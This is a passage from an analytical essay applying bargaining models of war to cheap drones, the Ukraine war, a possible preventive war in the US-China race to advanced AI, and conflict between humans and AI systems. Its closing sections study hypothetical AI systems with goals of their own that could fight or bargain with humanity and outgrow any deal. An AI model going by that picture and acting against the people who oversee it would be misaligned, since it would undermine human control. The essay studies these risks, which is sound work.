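The last step does not follow, because two states could accept a model without agreeing on who would win, just as chess players agree on the rules without agreeing on the winner. Each state could keep its forces secret until the computer ran. But each would have reason to exaggerate its forces, so someone would have to check them. Opening their arsenals to inspection would itself remove much of the uncertainty that makes bargaining fail.

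### When lower costs make war more likely

Gartzke's prediction of more frequent wars depends on whose costs fall. In the opening examples of Fearon's model, war became more likely when only the side making demands could fight more cheaply, but its likelihood didn't change when both sides' costs fell in proportion. A general formula can also be used to calculate how much the wars would waste. The numbers below are illustrative and come from neither Gartzke nor Fearon.

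As in the earlier examples, A makes one demand over a prize worth 100 without knowing how much B would lose by fighting. A's own loss is a, and B's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and C. Suppose A demands y more than it could expect to win in a war, before costs. B fights if its own loss would be smaller than y, which happens with probability y/C. A therefore gains y with probability 1 − y/C and loses a with probability y/C. Its best choice is y = (C − a)/2, as long as C is larger than a, and the chance of war is then

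1/2 − a/(2C).

The table gives the results when A has a 60% chance of winning.

| Situation | A's loss (a) | Largest possible loss for B (C) | Chance of war | Average combined loss if they fight | Expected waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive weapons | 10 | 40 | 37.5% | 17.5 | 6.6 |
| Both sides' losses halved | 5 | 20 | 37.5% | 8.8 | 3.3 |
| Only A's losses halved | 5 | 40 | 43.8% | 13.8 | 6.0 |
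| Only B's losses halved | 10 | 20 | 25% | 12.5 | 3.1 |

When both sides' losses from fighting halve, wars are as common as before and the expected waste halves. When only the losses of A, the country making demands, halve, each war wastes less but wars become more common, so the expected waste falls by less than a tenth. When only the losses of B, the threatened country, fall, wars become rarer because A can no longer rely on B's fear of fighting and demands less. Cheap drones could therefore prevent wars if the threatened country has them, but cause wars if the country making demands does.

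In the example, a war is a single event with a fixed price. A real war that costs half as much each month but lasts more than twice as long costs more in total.

### Millions of drones and a front that hardly moves

When drones became cheap, Ukraine used more of them instead of using the same number and saving the money. The London think tank RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023. In July 2026, President Zelensky said that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year, or more than 800,000 a month, and is aiming for 20 million a year (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures losses and the second measures production.

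Most of them seem to be first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching live video from an onboard camera. Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, put the year's output of FPV drones alone at 8 to 9 million in an interview reported in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). He added that Ukraine was making even more bombers and interceptors, which is hard to reconcile with Zelensky's total of 10 million. Both men are on one side of the war and have reason to overstate production, so their figures indicate only its rough scale.

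Procurement records show the same trend. Ukraine's defence ministry said in October that drone deliveries had risen almost 3.7 times. UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026) reports that contracts for FPV drones signed by then exceeded those for the whole of 2025 by 54%. These figures measure purchases, not factory output, and may have grown partly because foreign governments paid for more.

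Ukraine's main weapon, the FPV drone, is cheap even in huge quantities. At an assumed price of $500 each, 9 million would cost $4.5 billion. That is about a quarter of the European Union defence support for 2026 that was available to Ukraine and still unspent in October, which Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) puts at €15.4 billion, or some $17.2 billion.

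The war is weaker evidence about AI because so far it mostly shows what happens when precise weapons become cheap and plentiful while people still control them. A person steers an FPV drone, and Firsov describes commanders following enemy movements on screens while reconnaissance drones find targets and FPV drones attack them. More autonomous weapons are being developed. Britain, for instance, has signed an agreement to use Ukrainian battlefield data to develop swarms of AI-controlled drones.

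The drones seem to favour the defender on the ground. Firsov said that Russian assault groups could include dozens of people early in the war but now often have only a few, because larger groups are easy to see and hit. Russia's advances slowed throughout 2026, and MyPortal's *Xρήσιμες οι συνομιλίες Πούτιν με Γουίτκοφ και Κούσνερ λέει το Κρεμλίνο*, a Greek news report from November, found that Russia had made no significant territorial gains that year. Drones are unlikely to be the only reason, since Ukrainian soldiers have also held their positions stubbornly despite heavy losses.

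Daily Sabah's *Putin holds firm on Ukraine demands, offers brief cease-fire* (2026) reports that the war has killed hundreds of thousands of people and forced millions more to flee their homes. The Ukrainian defence ministry says that drones reduce the risk to its soldiers, which may well be true of particular tasks, such as finding an enemy position. But drones may not reduce deaths in the war as a whole, because they also kill soldiers on the other side, and because armies that can hold a front cheaply can fight for longer.

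Cheap long-range drones have also extended the war far beyond the front. Ukraine has repeatedly hit Russian oil refineries, and MyPortal reports that the strikes caused fuel shortages in Russia over the summer, which returned in some regions in November. Russia has attacked Ukrainian infrastructure and cities with drones and missiles. Gândul's *Europenii, chemați la Washington pentru negocierile privind Ucraina* reports that five people died in Kyiv on 3 December, the third straight day of deadly daytime attacks, while American and European officials discussed peace in Washington.

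These attacks fit Gartzke's warning about civilians, but they do not confirm his explanation. He expected armies to attack civilians because few soldiers would be left on the battlefield, but both sides in Ukraine still have very many soldiers there. Russia has other motives for striking cities, such as exhausting the population and damaging the economy. Testing his explanation would require a war in which machines had largely replaced soldiers.

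Ferguson (2025), in *Ghost in the Machine*, takes a similar view of the future but starts from the ancient historian Thucydides. He argues that fear, honour and interest drive people to war, and that machines do not change this. He expects human passions to make machine wars "easier to start, harder to finish", and no less messy for soldiers and civilians. He thinks killing people will remain the aim because human suffering most affects a government's will to continue.

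Ferguson compares today's enthusiasm for drones with President Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear weapons in the 1950s. Nuclear weapons were meant to provide security with a smaller army, but they did not deter small wars and were not a usable way to fight them. He notes that Russia invaded Ukraine, the second-largest country in Europe, with only about 150,000 troops, a quarter of the number the Soviet Union had used against Czechoslovakia in 1968. He links this shortage of troops to Russia's growing dependence on rockets and drones after the invasion.

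The war in Ukraine supports the second half of his prediction better than the first. Russia invaded with tanks and infantry when neither side had nearly as many drones as they do now, so cheap drones are very unlikely to have encouraged the invasion. The war has been hard to end, but how long a war lasts may depend as much on whether one side is short of drones as on whether drones are used. Armenia had no effective defense against Azerbaijan's drones in 2020, and that war was short.

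### Surviving as proof of strength

If the two sides learn what to expect by fighting, it is puzzling that this takes them years. They can exchange offers at any time, so a few weeks of war ought to be enough. Some economists and political scientists have recently attributed the delay to the kind of information the sides are hiding.

Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, model a government and a rebel group, or two states, that exchange offers while they fight. Suppose one side does not know how much the other minds fighting. Each time its offer is refused, it learns that its opponent is probably tougher than it had hoped, so it has good reason to improve the offer at once. The opponent expects this and holds out for the better offer. If the two can exchange offers quickly, they reach an agreement and end the war almost immediately.

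Hidden military strength has a different effect. An opponent that is secretly weak may soon collapse, so a generous offer could give away something that a little more fighting would have won. Like a used-car buyer who fears the car is a bad one, the side making offers waits for more evidence, and in the model it may reasonably wait for years. Fearon and Jin add that, unlike an ordinary buyer and seller, the two sides can learn while they wait, as if haggling over the car while driving it across the country.

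This is a problem for Gartzke's argument. He expects machine wars to drag on because fighting with machines reveals so little about resolve, but in this model uncertainty about how much the other side minds the costs causes hardly any delay. The two views can be partly reconciled, because a government's resolve also affects how long it can keep fighting before its army or its political support gives way. If resolve matters in this way, it is a kind of strength, and hiding it can prolong a war.

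In *Long Wars*, Baliga and Sjöström (2026) show that this delay can be unavoidable even though the war is wasteful. Player A makes repeated offers to player B, who is either strong or weak and knows which. Either player may collapse at any time, and a weak B is more likely to collapse than a strong one. A strong B will accept only a large share of the prize, because it expects to do well if the war continues. A weak B can get that share too by refusing smaller offers, as a strong B would. If A initially thinks B is likely enough to be weak, it will not offer the large share until B has survived long enough to make its strength believable.

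The result holds even if the two sides can exchange offers as fast as they like and bind themselves to keep any deal. Those abilities would not have ended the war, because A would still not have known what kind of opponent it faced.

Baliga and Sjöström do not discuss what happens when weapons become cheaper, but the formulas in their 2023 draft of *Long Wars* imply an answer. In one equilibrium, a weak B pretends to be strong until almost the end, and A fights until its estimate of the chance that B is weak falls to a threshold. If each year of fighting destroys less, A is willing to wait for stronger evidence that B is strong, so the threshold is lower and the war lasts longer.

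In a made-up example, a weak B collapses at a rate of 0.5 a year, which gives it about a 39% chance of collapsing within the first year. A and a strong B each collapse at a rate of 0.1 a year, which gives each about a 10% chance. Both players discount the future at 5% a year. The prize yields a benefit every year. While the war lasts, fighting destroys part of that benefit and the two players share the rest equally. The table shows what happens if B is strong and neither side collapses first.

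| A's initial estimate of the chance that B is weak | Share of the yearly benefit that fighting destroys | Length of the war | Total loss, in years of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 3.9 years | 1.6 |
| 60% | 20% | 5.9 years | 1.2 |
| 20% | 40% | no war | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 1.4 years | 0.3 |

When A starts out fairly confident that B is weak, halving the yearly cost of fighting makes the war about 50% longer, so the total loss falls by only a quarter. When A starts out doubtful, it makes an acceptable offer at once if fighting is expensive, but goes to war if fighting is cheaper, because finding out whether B is weak is then worth the losses. Cheaper fighting can thus reduce the waste in disputes that would have led to war anyway, while creating waste in disputes that would have ended peacefully.

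Outside help can prolong a war in this model too. Weapons that only a strong B can use make being strong more valuable, so a weak B gains more by pretending to be strong, and A demands that B fight longer to prove its strength. In the same equilibrium, sanctions that make A more likely to collapse also lengthen the war, because they increase the share that a strong B insists on. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that outsiders who want to help a weak defender should give overwhelming support or risk making things worse, although a strong defender benefits either way.

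Ukraine partly fits this description. Russia is the larger country and has the power to attack, and in 2022 many people expected Ukraine to collapse quickly. Ukraine has since shown its strength by surviving for almost five years, while Western weapons arrived in stages and Russia faced sanctions. Under the model, Russia should have become steadily more willing to make an acceptable offer, but its terms have hardly changed.

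One possible reason is that Ukraine's strength depends on decisions in other countries, so its survival so far is an imperfect guide to the future. Zelensky said in November that the Democrats' gains in Congress and the French election of 2027 could open "a window of opportunity" for peace, but a change of government abroad could also reduce the support Ukraine receives. Fearon and Jin suggest another reason, which is that when the two sides cannot bind themselves to a deal, a concession may reveal weakness and lead the other side to ask for more. In their model, the side making offers may then go a long time proposing only terms that everyone knows the other will refuse, until the military situation becomes clear enough for a sudden change.

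### What blocks a settlement in Ukraine

Negotiators have had no trouble arranging meetings. Focus's *Продуктивная встреча* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists talks in Oslo and St Petersburg on 20 and 21 October, in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November and in Moscow on 12 November, before the Washington meeting of 3 December. AP's *US envoys meet with Putin in the Kremlin after Ukraine talks* reports that Russian and Ukrainian representatives negotiated directly in Abu Dhabi for the first time in nine months. The two sides agreed there to exchange a large number of prisoners but made no other major breakthrough. In October the two armies also kept a week-long truce around Oleshky, an occupied town in southern Ukraine, and hundreds of stranded residents left.

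These limited deals show that the two governments can reach and carry out an agreement quickly when both want one. Slow procedure therefore explains little of the delay here, although it is the obstacle on which the argument for efficient war relies most.

Russia and Ukraine disagree widely on peace terms. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Russia, Ukraine, US set for peace talks* (2026), President Putin wants Ukraine to withdraw from four regions that Russia annexed but never fully captured, give up joining NATO and accept strict limits on its armed forces. He refuses a general ceasefire because he says Ukraine would use it to rest its troops and rearm. Zelensky will not hand over land that Russia has failed to take. He wants a ceasefire first and a guarantee similar to NATO's, under which allies would treat an attack on Ukraine as an attack on themselves.

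Much of this is a commitment problem. Ukraine fears that Russia would invade again after a peace treaty, and some European governments have considered sending troops to prevent it. Putin told the American envoys that Russia would treat those troops as targets and that the war "would resume immediately". The troops would make a Russian promise believable to Ukraine, but they also give Russia a reason not to sign.

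American officials disagree about how close a deal is. Jared Kushner, one of President Trump's envoys, spoke of "significant progress" after the December meeting, but Fakti's *Witkoff and Kushner Discussed Ending the War with Three Countries* reports that nobody announced specific terms, guarantees or a date for the next round. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told NATO foreign ministers that Putin does not really want peace, according to Focus, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Ukraine's supporters do not fully agree either. *US and Europe work on peace concepts for Moscow* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a closed briefing at which Kushner said that Putin sees NATO as aimed at him, and senators of both parties replied that it is.

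A lasting peace would require monitors, a large Ukrainian army and perhaps European troops for decades. That would be a heavy burden, but it is hard to see how it could be worse than a war that has killed hundreds of thousands of people and damaged cities and industry in both countries. In a settlement, one side's loss of territory would mostly be offset by the other's gain, as it was in Karabakh, but the people who live there would come under a government that many of them reject, or would have to leave their homes.

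Russia's refusal to accept less than its present terms does not show what a settlement would cost, even if, as a defender of efficient war could argue, it makes a settlement impossible for now. It may show only that Putin still expects to win more by fighting, or that he bears too little of the loss himself. The fighting has not made a later settlement easier. Russia now demands land that it did not hold at the start, and both sides have more dead and more destruction to explain to their people. Whenever the war ends, the governments will still have to agree on a border, guarantees and the size of Ukraine's army, so R remains large.

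Cheap drones could raise or lower the cost of that settlement. They make a ceasefire more dangerous to accept, because a country that builds 10 million a year could stockpile 5 million during a six-month ceasefire, although older models would soon become outdated. But they could also make peace cheaper to protect once it held. Firsov says that drones already let Ukraine watch the line of contact and hold back Russian troops. A country that can guard a 1,200-kilometre front this way may need fewer foreign soldiers to feel safe. Russia's demand for strict limits on the Ukrainian armed forces could remove this protection if the limits covered drones.

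## Preventive war in the race to advanced AI

Ukraine's fear that Russia would invade again after a peace treaty makes their war hard to end, and similar fears can start wars. Some people expect the race between the United States and China to build advanced AI to end in a preventive war, with one side attacking because it expects to be weaker later. Such a war would waste resources, but the state that started it might be acting rationally.

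### A promise the rising side would break

Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), explains how two states that understand each other perfectly can still fight. For example, suppose that A and B dispute something that yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. They can agree on a new division each period, or they can fight once, with the winner taking everything from then on. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, whichever period it happens in. A has an 80% chance of winning in the first period but only a 20% chance in the second, when B, the rising side, will propose the division.

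If A fights at once, it can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it keeps the peace, B can give it at most the whole first-period benefit of 1. In the second period A could get only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 by fighting, so B will offer it no more than that. Peace is worth at most 1.1 to A, so A attacks to get the higher expected payoff.

The war leaves the two sides 1.8 to share, 0.2 less than peace. A can expect 1.5 from the war and B 0.3, so both would prefer a deal that gave A 1.6 and B 0.4. B could offer A everything now and 0.6 later, but B would later gain by giving A only 0.1. A can foresee this, so it has no reason to accept the promise, even if B makes it sincerely.

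| A's chance of winning in the second period | Value to A of fighting now | Most that A can get from peace |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The speed of A's decline causes the war, not its weakness alone. If A had only a 20% chance from the start, fighting would bring it 0.3 and peace up to 1.1, so it would have no reason to attack. If A's chance has fallen only to 70% by the time the two sides bargain again, B can compensate A for the loss and they stay at peace. For peace to last in a longer rivalry, any such loss would have to be small enough to compensate at each later bargain.

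Under Powell's general condition, bargaining fails when the shift in power within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the whole prize minus what the two sides could secure by fighting. He uses this condition to connect the three commitment problems that Fearon had described separately. A state that declines to strike first lets its opponent do so, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Giving up a mountain pass can have the same effect if whoever holds it would probably win the next war. The condition does not require the parties to be states, so it could also apply if AI systems were gaining power over people.

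Lowering the cost of fighting can make preventive wars more common. Suppose that A's chance of winning falls to 50% and that A, not B, makes the second offer. A has to leave B only what B could get by fighting, 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so peace is worth up to 1.6 to A, against 1.5 for war. If AI cuts each side's cost of fighting to 0.02, war is worth 1.58 to A and peace at most 1.52, so A attacks. The war wastes only 0.04, but it would not have happened if each side's cost had stayed at 0.1. When B makes the second offer, as in the first example, equal cuts in the two sides' costs don't affect A's choice, because they raise what A can demand later by as much as they raise the value of fighting now.

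Powell distinguishes these wars from ones that states fight because deterrence makes peace too costly, which is the problem Coe saw in Iraq. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the expense of always being ready to do the Soviet Union more harm than it could do in return. He feared that if the expense continued indefinitely, it would either "drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship, and that the United States might have to consider starting the war at the best moment. He seems to have believed that deterrence would work and worried only about paying for it. The United States kept paying, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without a war between the two countries.

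### The case for expecting a war over AI

People on online forums about AI risk have argued that AI could cause a preventive war. Their argument adds to this model the prediction that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might outgrow the rest of the world, invent weapons that nobody could resist or disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Countries can now punish a state for breaking a treaty by reducing trade or military cooperation with it. They could not punish a state with such a large lead, so they could not rely on its earlier promises.

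On this view, a rival would go to war because it could not trust the leading country, not because it objected to the technology. A country that could count on a share of the new wealth and on being left alone would do far better to accept those terms than to risk a nuclear war.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. Analysts can use satellite images to count tanks and estimate a data centre's capacity, but not to see which programs run inside it. Companies may also keep their best systems to themselves. Yet more openness might not prevent a war. According to Powell, Britain became more certain about Hitler's aims during 1939, and it fought because it concluded that it was unwilling to satisfy them. A government that learned exactly how far ahead its rival was might likewise become more willing to attack.

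*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes differing views on whether a faster race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be more dangerous. AGI roughly means AI that can do a wide range of important tasks at least as well as people. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which rivals don't know how capable each other's systems are, and that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself a risk, because competitors neglect safety and security to stay ahead.

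Powell's model gives another reason to worry about a fast race, which could shift power suddenly. Kreps is concerned with miscalculation, a different cause of war. A faster race might therefore reduce one danger and increase the other.

### Sabotage in place of war

If a sudden shift in power would cause a war, rivals could try to stop the shift without going to war. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it "mutually assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the Cold War's mutually assured destruction. As Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) describe it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, rivals would use preventive sabotage against a state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI.

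In the two-period example, suppose A can sabotage B's programme, which leaves each side 0.05 worse off but keeps A's chance of winning at 70% instead of letting it fall to 20%. A can then get up to 1.55 without a war, slightly more than the 1.5 it would get by fighting. The two sides together waste 0.1 instead of the 0.2 they would waste in a war, or nothing if B holds back because of the threat alone. But if sabotage keeps A's chance at only 60%, A can get at most 1.45 and still prefers war, so the proposal depends on how well sabotage works as well as on how little it wastes.

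Interference with a rival's AI programme would probably have to continue for years, because the rival can repair its data centres and train its models again. Each government would need to watch the other's programme and interfere whenever it recovered. This would be a costly peace like the containment of Iraq, except that each side would be containing the other and both would have nuclear weapons.

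Karl Mueller of RAND, who contributed a chapter to Kreps and colleagues, explains why this kind of attack might be hard to deter. A saboteur that risks very little may act even if it will probably fail. It may also hope to escape blame, especially if it uses a cyberattack or a small team of agents. Threatening the saboteur's own AI programme in return may not work, since a state that is losing the race might be happy to lose a weaker programme if it can destroy a stronger one. The victim could threaten something worse, but the saboteur might then doubt that it would carry out the threat.

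These points make the threat of sabotage more believable, which helps the proposal. They also mean that governments might sabotage programmes that posed no great danger, and might answer a small attack with a larger one. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls the plan compelling but rejects threats of preventive war in favour of restraint, assurance and resilience.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare for rivals' AI-enabled forces, whether or not it wins the race. In the model, this lowers the value of attacking without requiring either side to trust the other.

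### Why RAND researchers think war unlikely

RAND, an American research organisation, has produced much of the sceptical work on this question. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2025, Zachary Burdette, Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak examined six routes to war. According to RAND's summary, these are:

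1. AI gives a state military or economic advantages that tempt it to attack.
2. A state fears that a rival will gain such advantages and attacks first.
3. AI makes aggression cheaper in lives and equipment.
4. AI causes unrest at home, and leaders try to divert public anger towards a foreign enemy.
5. An AI system takes military action by accident or outside human control.
6. AI advisers give leaders mistaken or overly warlike advice.

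The third route is close to the claim about cheap fighting that the argument for efficient war relies on. The four researchers thought none of the six routes was likely to start a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight provide further protection. These are good reasons, but AI could weaken some of these restraints. Human oversight, for example, offers less protection if officials have only minutes to check a system's recommendations.

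In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) looked more closely at the second route. They analysed three scenarios and concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same findings.

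The two-period example suggests why a monopolist might be more dangerous. Suppose a state with a monopoly has a 95% chance of winning a war now, but only a 50% chance once its rival catches up. Fighting now is worth 1.8 to it, and peace is worth at most 1.4. A second state, level with its rival but falling behind, has a 50% chance now and a 20% chance later. Fighting now is worth only 0.9 to it, and peace is worth up to 1.1. The monopolist has more to gain from a war now, and its rival cannot offer enough in one period to make up for what the monopolist would lose by waiting.

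This comparison depends on how valuable the future is. If AI made the second period worth 5 instead of 1, the state falling behind would get 2.9 by fighting and at most 1.9 from peace, so it too would attack. Leaders who expect AI to bring explosive economic growth therefore have a stronger motive for preventive war than leaders who expect an ordinary new technology, even if the growth never comes.

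The RAND paper also finds that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops AGI first, a result highlighted in the newsletter Import AI. So government advisers who persuade officials that AI will soon be extremely powerful may encourage precautions, but they may also make an attack look more reasonable.

A RAND exercise supports part of this concern. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) asked participants how the American government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Slow bureaucracy would therefore hinder aggressive action in this case, although the argument for efficient war treats it as an obstacle to peace. However, the exercise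 involved no real risk, and participants might be more cautious if they faced nuclear retaliation.

### Nuclear weapons and slow adoption

Fearon accepts the logic of preventive war, which his 1995 article helped establish, but doubts that AI will shift power enough to cause such a war between nuclear states. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state with AGI still could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed opponent. To do that, it would have to destroy the opponent's weapons before the opponent could use them, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

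A first strike would have to disable or destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed in an operation that nobody could test beforehand, and the defender could add decoys. If the attacker tried to disable the weapons through computer networks, the defender could isolate its control systems more strictly. Even a perfect missile shield would not rule out nuclear retaliation, because a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities or release them from undersea drones near ports.

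North Korea already has this kind of protection. Its population is less than half South Korea's and its economy is tiny, but Fearon thinks its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win even if its army is weaker.

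The same risk is a reason not to start a preventive war. Suppose any war brings a 10% chance of a nuclear exchange in which each side would lose 10. This lowers the expected value of war by 1, so in the original example war is worth 0.5 to A instead of 1.5. Peace is still worth up to 1, because B can give A everything in the first period. A would attack only if it expected to lose much more later, for instance because it thought B's AI would disable A's nuclear weapons and make A's survival depend on B.

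Fearon's argument is strongest against claims that AI will soon make nuclear weapons useless. He admits that the argument would fail if an AI could control the minds of officers and political leaders, but nuclear vulnerability might then be one of the smaller problems. He also thinks states might respond to better AI by building more weapons or changing how they control them, which could be dangerous in a crisis. Early adopters might seize marginal territory where vital interests are not at stake, and he cites Azerbaijan's use of drones in Nagorno-Karabakh as an earlier case.

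Fearon's analysis can prevent a war only if the governments concerned find it persuasive, and they may not. Mueller argues that leaders' expectations about AI matter more for stability than the technical facts do. Brundage warns that a state convinced that a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear forces might feel it had to strike first.

Slow adoption makes a sudden shift in military power less likely. A design for a drone swarm has little military use until factories can build it and soldiers have learned to use it, and Fearon expects both to take time. Danzig complains that armed forces absorb AI too slowly, but this slowness would weaken the motive for preventive war, because the rival's odds of winning would fall gradually. In 2025 Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s and thought that economies and armies would need more than a few years after that to integrate it. Brundage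 expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. The two forecasts are partly compatible, since AI could become capable of work before any army has reorganised to use it.

It may also be unclear who is winning the race. Mueller suggests that China might let American companies do the pioneering work, then copy their results and put them to better use. A government with this plan would not expect to become much weaker, and an attack would destroy the research it hoped to copy or steal. Chinese leaders may also doubt that the US government could control an AGI owned by a private company.

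### Whether an attack would settle anything

Mueller lists many possible targets in a country's AI programme, including laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power plants, the models and the people who build them. An attacker can choose the weakest, and defending them all would be very expensive. But small attacks that a government could plausibly deny would probably do limited damage. Crippling the American AI industry with physical attacks would take a large campaign, and the United States would know who was responsible.

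In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. At least one American analyst has proposed that Washington consider strikes on Chinese data centres if China seems close to developing AGI first. The Iranian attacks show that a determined enemy can hit such buildings, but they are little evidence of whether bombing could stop a programme spread across a country the size of China or the United States.

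Even a successful attack might achieve less than the invasion of Iraq, which removed Saddam Hussein's government. If bombs destroyed a country's largest data centres, many of its researchers would survive and its government could rebuild in safer places. It would also have a stronger reason to hide the work and build weapons. The attacker would then have to continue its surveillance, and perhaps its bombing, for years. The settlement cost left after the war, R, could therefore be almost as high as before, and the war would have risked a nuclear exchange.

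A preventive war over AI would therefore almost certainly fail the condition W + R < S if both countries' losses count. People in other countries could also suffer badly, for instance if the war spread to Taiwan and damaged the chip factories that much of the world depends on. The attacking country might still expect to gain, so the war could happen even if it would be wasteful overall.

### What an agreement would have to do

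Sharing technology could help prevent a war where a promise of money would not. In the example, A attacks because it cannot trust B to pay later. If B shares enough of its technology now to keep A's chance of winning at 70%, peace is worth up to 1.6 to A and a war is unnecessary. B keeps at least 0.4, compared with the 0.3 it could expect from the war. But B would rather keep its technology and rise unchallenged, so it will share only if it takes the danger of an attack seriously. Mueller includes technology sharing among the rewards a leading state could use to make attacking it less attractive.

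An agreement to limit AI would be harder to check. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors would need extensive access to a country's military and economic secrets, which few governments would allow. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that make military systems recognisable, such as distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to valuable markets. Others have suggested that AI systems could monitor and enforce agreements.

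Governments' agreements on AI have so far been narrow. In late 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Biden agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes. This lowers the risk of one kind of accident, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for discussing AI. If an AI system attacked something without orders, its government could use the channel to explain what had happened before the other side retaliated. A government that suspected sabotage could also use it to ask, although the saboteur could lie. The channel does not by itself solve the commitment problem. To do that, the two countries would need a way to slow the shift in power, or an arrangement that the stronger one could not abandon once it was ahead.

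## Conflict between humans and AI systems that cannot own or contract

American and Chinese officials can meet, sign an agreement and offer each other something for keeping it. An AI system could not lawfully do any of this, even if it had its own goals and the means to fight for them, because the law treats it as property. It cannot own anything, make a contract or sue. It therefore faces a greater obstacle than a landholder in Norman England, who could sell land with other people's consent. If a legal obstacle can ever make fighting more efficient than settling, this one should do so.

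No AI system has gone to war with humanity, so the people who study the possibility rely on simple models and comparisons with human wars. They consider future systems whose goals conflict with people's, that can anticipate what people will do, and that are roughly as powerful as people. Humans could switch off a much weaker system, and a much stronger one might win so easily that it had no reason to bargain.

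### Whether different goals would lead to war

In online debates about AI risk, some people argue that an AI with different goals would probably make a deal with humans. War usually uses up more resources than trade, and the bargaining model does not require the two sides to share any values. Economists often assume that people, firms and countries care nothing for outsiders, but still expect them to trade most of the time. Proponents also ask what would happen if scientists engineered some people to be far more intelligent, or copied human minds onto computers. Most people expect the new minds to trade with ordinary humans, even after becoming much more powerful.

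That expectation may depend on the belief that engineered humans would keep human sympathies. Sympathy cannot fully explain peace, because people presumably felt it in 1500, when war was more common. But the bargaining model predicts a deal only if the two sides roughly agree on who would win and can trust each other to keep their promises.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, accepts the model but argues that these conditions are less likely to hold between AI and humans than between two human states. In his version, war destroys a fraction of everything in dispute, and each side values war at what is left multiplied by its own estimate of its chance of winning. If war would destroy 20% and both sides give the AI a 70% chance of winning, war is worth 56 out of 100 to the AI and 24 to humans, which leaves 20 to bargain over. If humans instead think they have a 60% chance, war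 is worth 48 to them. The two sides then want at least 104 between them, which is more than the 100 available, so no deal is possible.

No deal is possible when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1/(1 − d), where d is the share of the disputed value that war would destroy. If war destroys 20%, the estimates must total more than 125% to rule out a deal. If better weapons reduce the destruction to 4%, a total of 105% is enough. Less destructive war therefore allows a smaller amount of overconfidence to prevent a deal.

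Goldstein, a philosopher, gives many reasons why nobody could estimate well each side's chances of winning a war between humans and AI. Developers often measure AI with something like a multiple-choice exam, and nobody can tell from the scores who would win a war. The two sides might fight over computer networks instead of land, with no earlier war to learn from. Biological weapons would not harm a computer. AI systems also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, and researchers cannot reliably work out a system's plans from its inner workings.

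He recognises that the two sides might still agree if they were equally unsure. But an AI might analyse the evidence very differently from a person. Many people also doubt that AI could act on goals of its own, so they might feel certain of winning and see nobody to negotiate with. The AI could demonstrate what it can do, but this might cause real damage or help people improve their defences.

### Deals that change who is stronger

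Even if both sides agreed on the odds of winning, humans might not trust an AI to keep a deal once it was much stronger. The same commitment problem could lead two states to fight over AI. Goldstein expects AI to gain strength quickly. Developers can improve it fairly predictably by adding data and computing power, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and AI systems may increasingly improve one another. As in Powell's model, sudden jumps in strength would be the most dangerous.

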